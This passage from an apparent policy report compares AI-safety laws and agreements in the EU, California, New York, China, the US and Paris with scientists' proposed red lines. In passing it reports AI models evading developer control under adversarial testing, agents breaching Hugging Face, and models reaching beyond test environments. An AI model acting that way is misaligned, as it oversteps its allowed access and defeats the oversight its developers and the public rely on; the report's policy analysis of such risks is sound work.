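Of the instruments here, the code has the most direct link to the scientists' IDAIS meetings. Yoshua Bengio, an IDAIS convener, signed the Venice statement in September 2024, and later that month the Commission named him chair of the code's working group on technical ways to reduce risk. He therefore helped write the document that tells companies how to comply with a binding law. It is hard to tell how much of his contribution came from IDAIS rather than his other work, which includes chairing the *International AI Safety Report*.

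### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks, and they can be held liable for not following them. A developer may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so California can enforce a promise to halt only until the developer removes it.

California's law covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident counts only if a model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's control. The law also covers models that a company uses only internally, and requires large developers to send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from that use.

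One duty comes close to the Beijing line on deception. A developer must report a model that deceives it to weaken the developer's controls or monitoring, if the behaviour makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The law excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, so GPT-6 Astra's successful evasions under adversarial testing would probably not count, even though they are good evidence of what the model can do.

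SB 1047, an earlier California bill, was much closer to what the scientists wanted. It would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required developers to be able to shut their models down. Bengio and Stuart Russell, both IDAIS conveners, publicly supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. The legislature then based SB 53 largely on their report, keeping the subjects of SB 1047 but dropping the ban on release.

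This history makes the Beijing statement an unlikely source for the law. SB 1047's sponsor introduced the bill in February 2024, before the statement existed, and the bill already dealt with weapons, cyberattacks and crimes by autonomous models. The campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety helped sponsor it, and the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, signed an IDAIS statement the following year. The law and the statements seem to come from the same circle of people rather than from each other.

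New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act close to California's law. New York kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents and added an oversight office in its financial regulator.

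Older laws may also bind a developer whose model causes harm. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action in San Francisco over the Hugging Face breach. The plaintiffs accuse it of violating California's computer fraud law and argue that its agents' autonomy is no defense. If they win, OpenAI will be liable for hacking that violates a red line it never signed. But a court can act only after harm has occurred, which is too late for the worst dangers on the Beijing list.

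### China

China requires more before launch than either the EU or California. A company that offers a generative AI service with the power to influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. In practice this works much like a licence, because the company can't legally open its chatbot to the Chinese public until it has done both.

The tests for the licence mostly check for political speech, discrimination, breaches of privacy and other content that the authorities don't want a chatbot to produce. A company could pass them all with a model capable of a serious cyberattack. The rules also exempt research and development that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they don't limit what it may train.

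In February 2024, China's main AI standards body published a technical document that mentioned most of the subjects of the scientists' red lines. The document told companies to be cautious about AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological and chemical weapons. But it set no tests for these dangers. It was published less than two weeks before the Beijing meeting, so the statement from that meeting could not have influenced it, though some of the Chinese scientists may have influenced both.

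An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law, effective from January 2026, supports AI ethics, risk monitoring and safety oversight. The new article sets a direction for the state but no threshold for developers. Chinese law already lets officials withhold a licence, so they could enforce a red line quickly if they adopted one. Companies that have signed the AIIA commitments would have little ground to object to testing.

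### How the rules compare with the Beijing lines

| Beijing red line | EU code | California and New York | Chinese rules | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication or self-improvement | Developers consider both abilities | Not named, but evading control counts | Mentioned, with no test | Not named |
| Power seeking | Developers consider the tendency | Not named, but evading control counts | Not named | Partly, as access to systems in unintended ways |
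| Weapons of mass destruction | Developers assess the risk | Developers assess the risk | Mentioned, with no test | Biological and chemical risks |
| Cyberattacks | Developers assess the risk | Developers assess the risk | Malware mentioned, with no test | Developers monitor the risk |
| Deceiving overseers | Developers consider whether models can evade oversight | Developers report serious cases | Mentioned, with no test | Partly, as alignment |

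In these texts, the governments chose duties to look for a danger, reduce it and report it. None of the texts bans building a system with a given ability, which is how the Beijing signatories worded three of their five lines. Officials can check whether a company has published a report more easily than they can prove what a model can do. These duties also let a company keep a valuable model if it finds good enough safeguards.

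### The White House accord

The American government has so far relied on companies' promises. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary framework under which developers share advanced models (CGTN, 2026). Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called it a step in the right direction but wanted the government to be able to block the release of systems that endanger national security.

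The agreement of 29 September goes further, because the companies signed it themselves. Its title is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, but *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that it is also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which joined the Seoul commitments, did not sign.

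Mascellino describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an external auditor or evaluator checks again. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The September text had no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards in place. The commitment on the board is weaker. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI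 task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as writing that each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by that same date.

A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies will also write the minimum standards themselves.

There is no known penalty for missing a deadline or ignoring an audit. Trump told reporters that the companies are "going to be policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Rivals have a reason to expose a company that cheats, but they can't see what happens inside it, and each may prefer a weak standard they can all easily meet.

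The Federal Trade Commission could offer another route. It can act against companies that deceive consumers, which might include companies that falsely claim in public to have followed the accord. Duball notes that Trump left the commission out when he listed agencies that could deal with misuse. But Andrew Ferguson, who became its chair in 2025, is a vice chair of the task force that set the deadlines. Nobody has said that the commission will use this power.

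The accord probably changes little at Anthropic and OpenAI, since both had outside evaluators in place or under contract before the December meeting. It may change more at Meta and xAI, which have been less open to outsiders. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord a start, and according to its text, governments may eventually turn the measures into law.

The IDAIS signatories at Oxford had asked for independent audits three years earlier, but the accord's structure seems to come from corporate finance. Large companies have long had internal controls over their accounts, internal auditors, external auditors and a board audit committee. The accord's language on hacking follows a run of incidents in 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached beyond their test environments. Corporate practice and these incidents are enough to explain the text, even if the scientists had no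 influence on it.

### Proposals in Congress

As of 4 December, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) described three major proposals to regulate frontier AI: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which is close to what the Venice signatories suggested. The SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

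None of the bills is law, and Trump opposed federal legislation when the companies signed the accord. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that an earlier House report on AI had become obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". As with recombinant DNA, the bills may still influence companies by making voluntary measures look less burdensome than legislation.

### The US-China dialogue

A company can argue that foreign rivals will carry on, and no national law can resolve that objection, so the scientists have put much of their hope in an agreement between Washington and Beijing. The two governments held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's state visit, they agreed to make the dialogue a standing one and to set up a channel for reporting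 AI incidents to each other.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as promising the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government as promising it "in November 2026". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that it would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two sides planned to share ways of testing models.

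Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control at all times. It mentions no separate session of the dialogue, and Bessent described none when he spoke about the trip the next day. The leaders' conversation may be all that took place, since neither side's account says that officials met to compare testing methods.

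Bessent did announce one specific limit. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him as saying that the United States and China agreed not to launch any "major military operation" without a human being involved. That would extend a November 2024 statement by President Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Xinhua's account contains only the general phrase about human control, so the more specific promise rests on Bessent's word. That promise also applies to armies and places no duty on frontier developers.

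The incident channel could matter more to companies, because a government can't warn another about an accident it hasn't heard of. OpenAI took a week to learn that its own agents had breached Hugging Face. California's law requires a report to the state within 15 days, and the White House accord, as Mascellino describes it, includes no duty to report incidents to the government. For the channel to work within hours, Washington will probably need a rule that makes developers report sooner. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the two governments haven't said who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert.

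The IDAIS signatories in Venice had asked for international agreements on AI emergencies, and several of them have good contacts in Beijing. They may have helped make the idea familiar to Chinese officials, but neither government credited them. Nuclear hotlines are also an obvious model, and the Hugging Face breach had just given both governments a reason to want one.

### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November the leaders of nine countries and the heads of nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*. The countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The companies were Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere, Hugging Face and three smaller firms. The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer.

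The developers promised to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks. They also promised to build ways to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". The shutdown promise goes further than most of the laws above, which barely cover models a company hasn't released. It is also close to what the Oxford signatories wanted in 2023, although they wanted governments to order the shutdown and the Declaration doesn't specify who would decide.

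Other promises are weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate", which is similar to the wording of the Seoul commitments. They acknowledge the danger that people will strip safeguards from downloadable models, but don't commit to any particular response. The signatories promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which adds little where no authority has set any.

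The governments promised employees confidential channels for reporting severe risks without fear of retaliation. After the dismissals at OpenAI, these channels could help a safety researcher more than another open letter would, if governments put them into law.

Governments, researchers and developers are also to work on a common framework for evaluating models, covering weapons, hacking, misalignment and loss of control. If that framework contains thresholds, the Seoul commitments would commit Mistral and Cohere to following them, because their home governments, France and Canada, signed in Paris. OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the thresholds don't apply to them because the United States didn't sign.

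The Declaration lists the efforts it builds on, so its sources are easier to trace than those of the other texts. The list includes the Seoul commitments, the G7's Hiroshima process, a September meeting of the UN Security Council and a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", but neither IDAIS nor the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*.

### The Global Call's deadline

The Global Call urged governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026, but by early December they had not done so. Trump and Xi are due to meet once more in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. However, a binding agreement on AI would need drafts and negotiators, and neither government has announced any.

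Governments have agreed to parts of the scientists' request. The EU has binding rules and large fines, but its law applies only to companies that do business in Europe. The Paris Declaration includes countries from four continents but sets no red lines or penalties. Trump and Xi may have agreed on a limit for armed forces, but there is no published text and no way to check whether either side complies.

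The organisers could reasonably reply that fifteen months was a short time for a treaty, and that a deadline can put pressure on governments even if they miss it. There was more movement between governments in the last four months of 2026 than in the year before. But much of it followed the Hugging Face breach, and the chief executives' warnings probably did more to start it than the deadline in the 2025 appeal.
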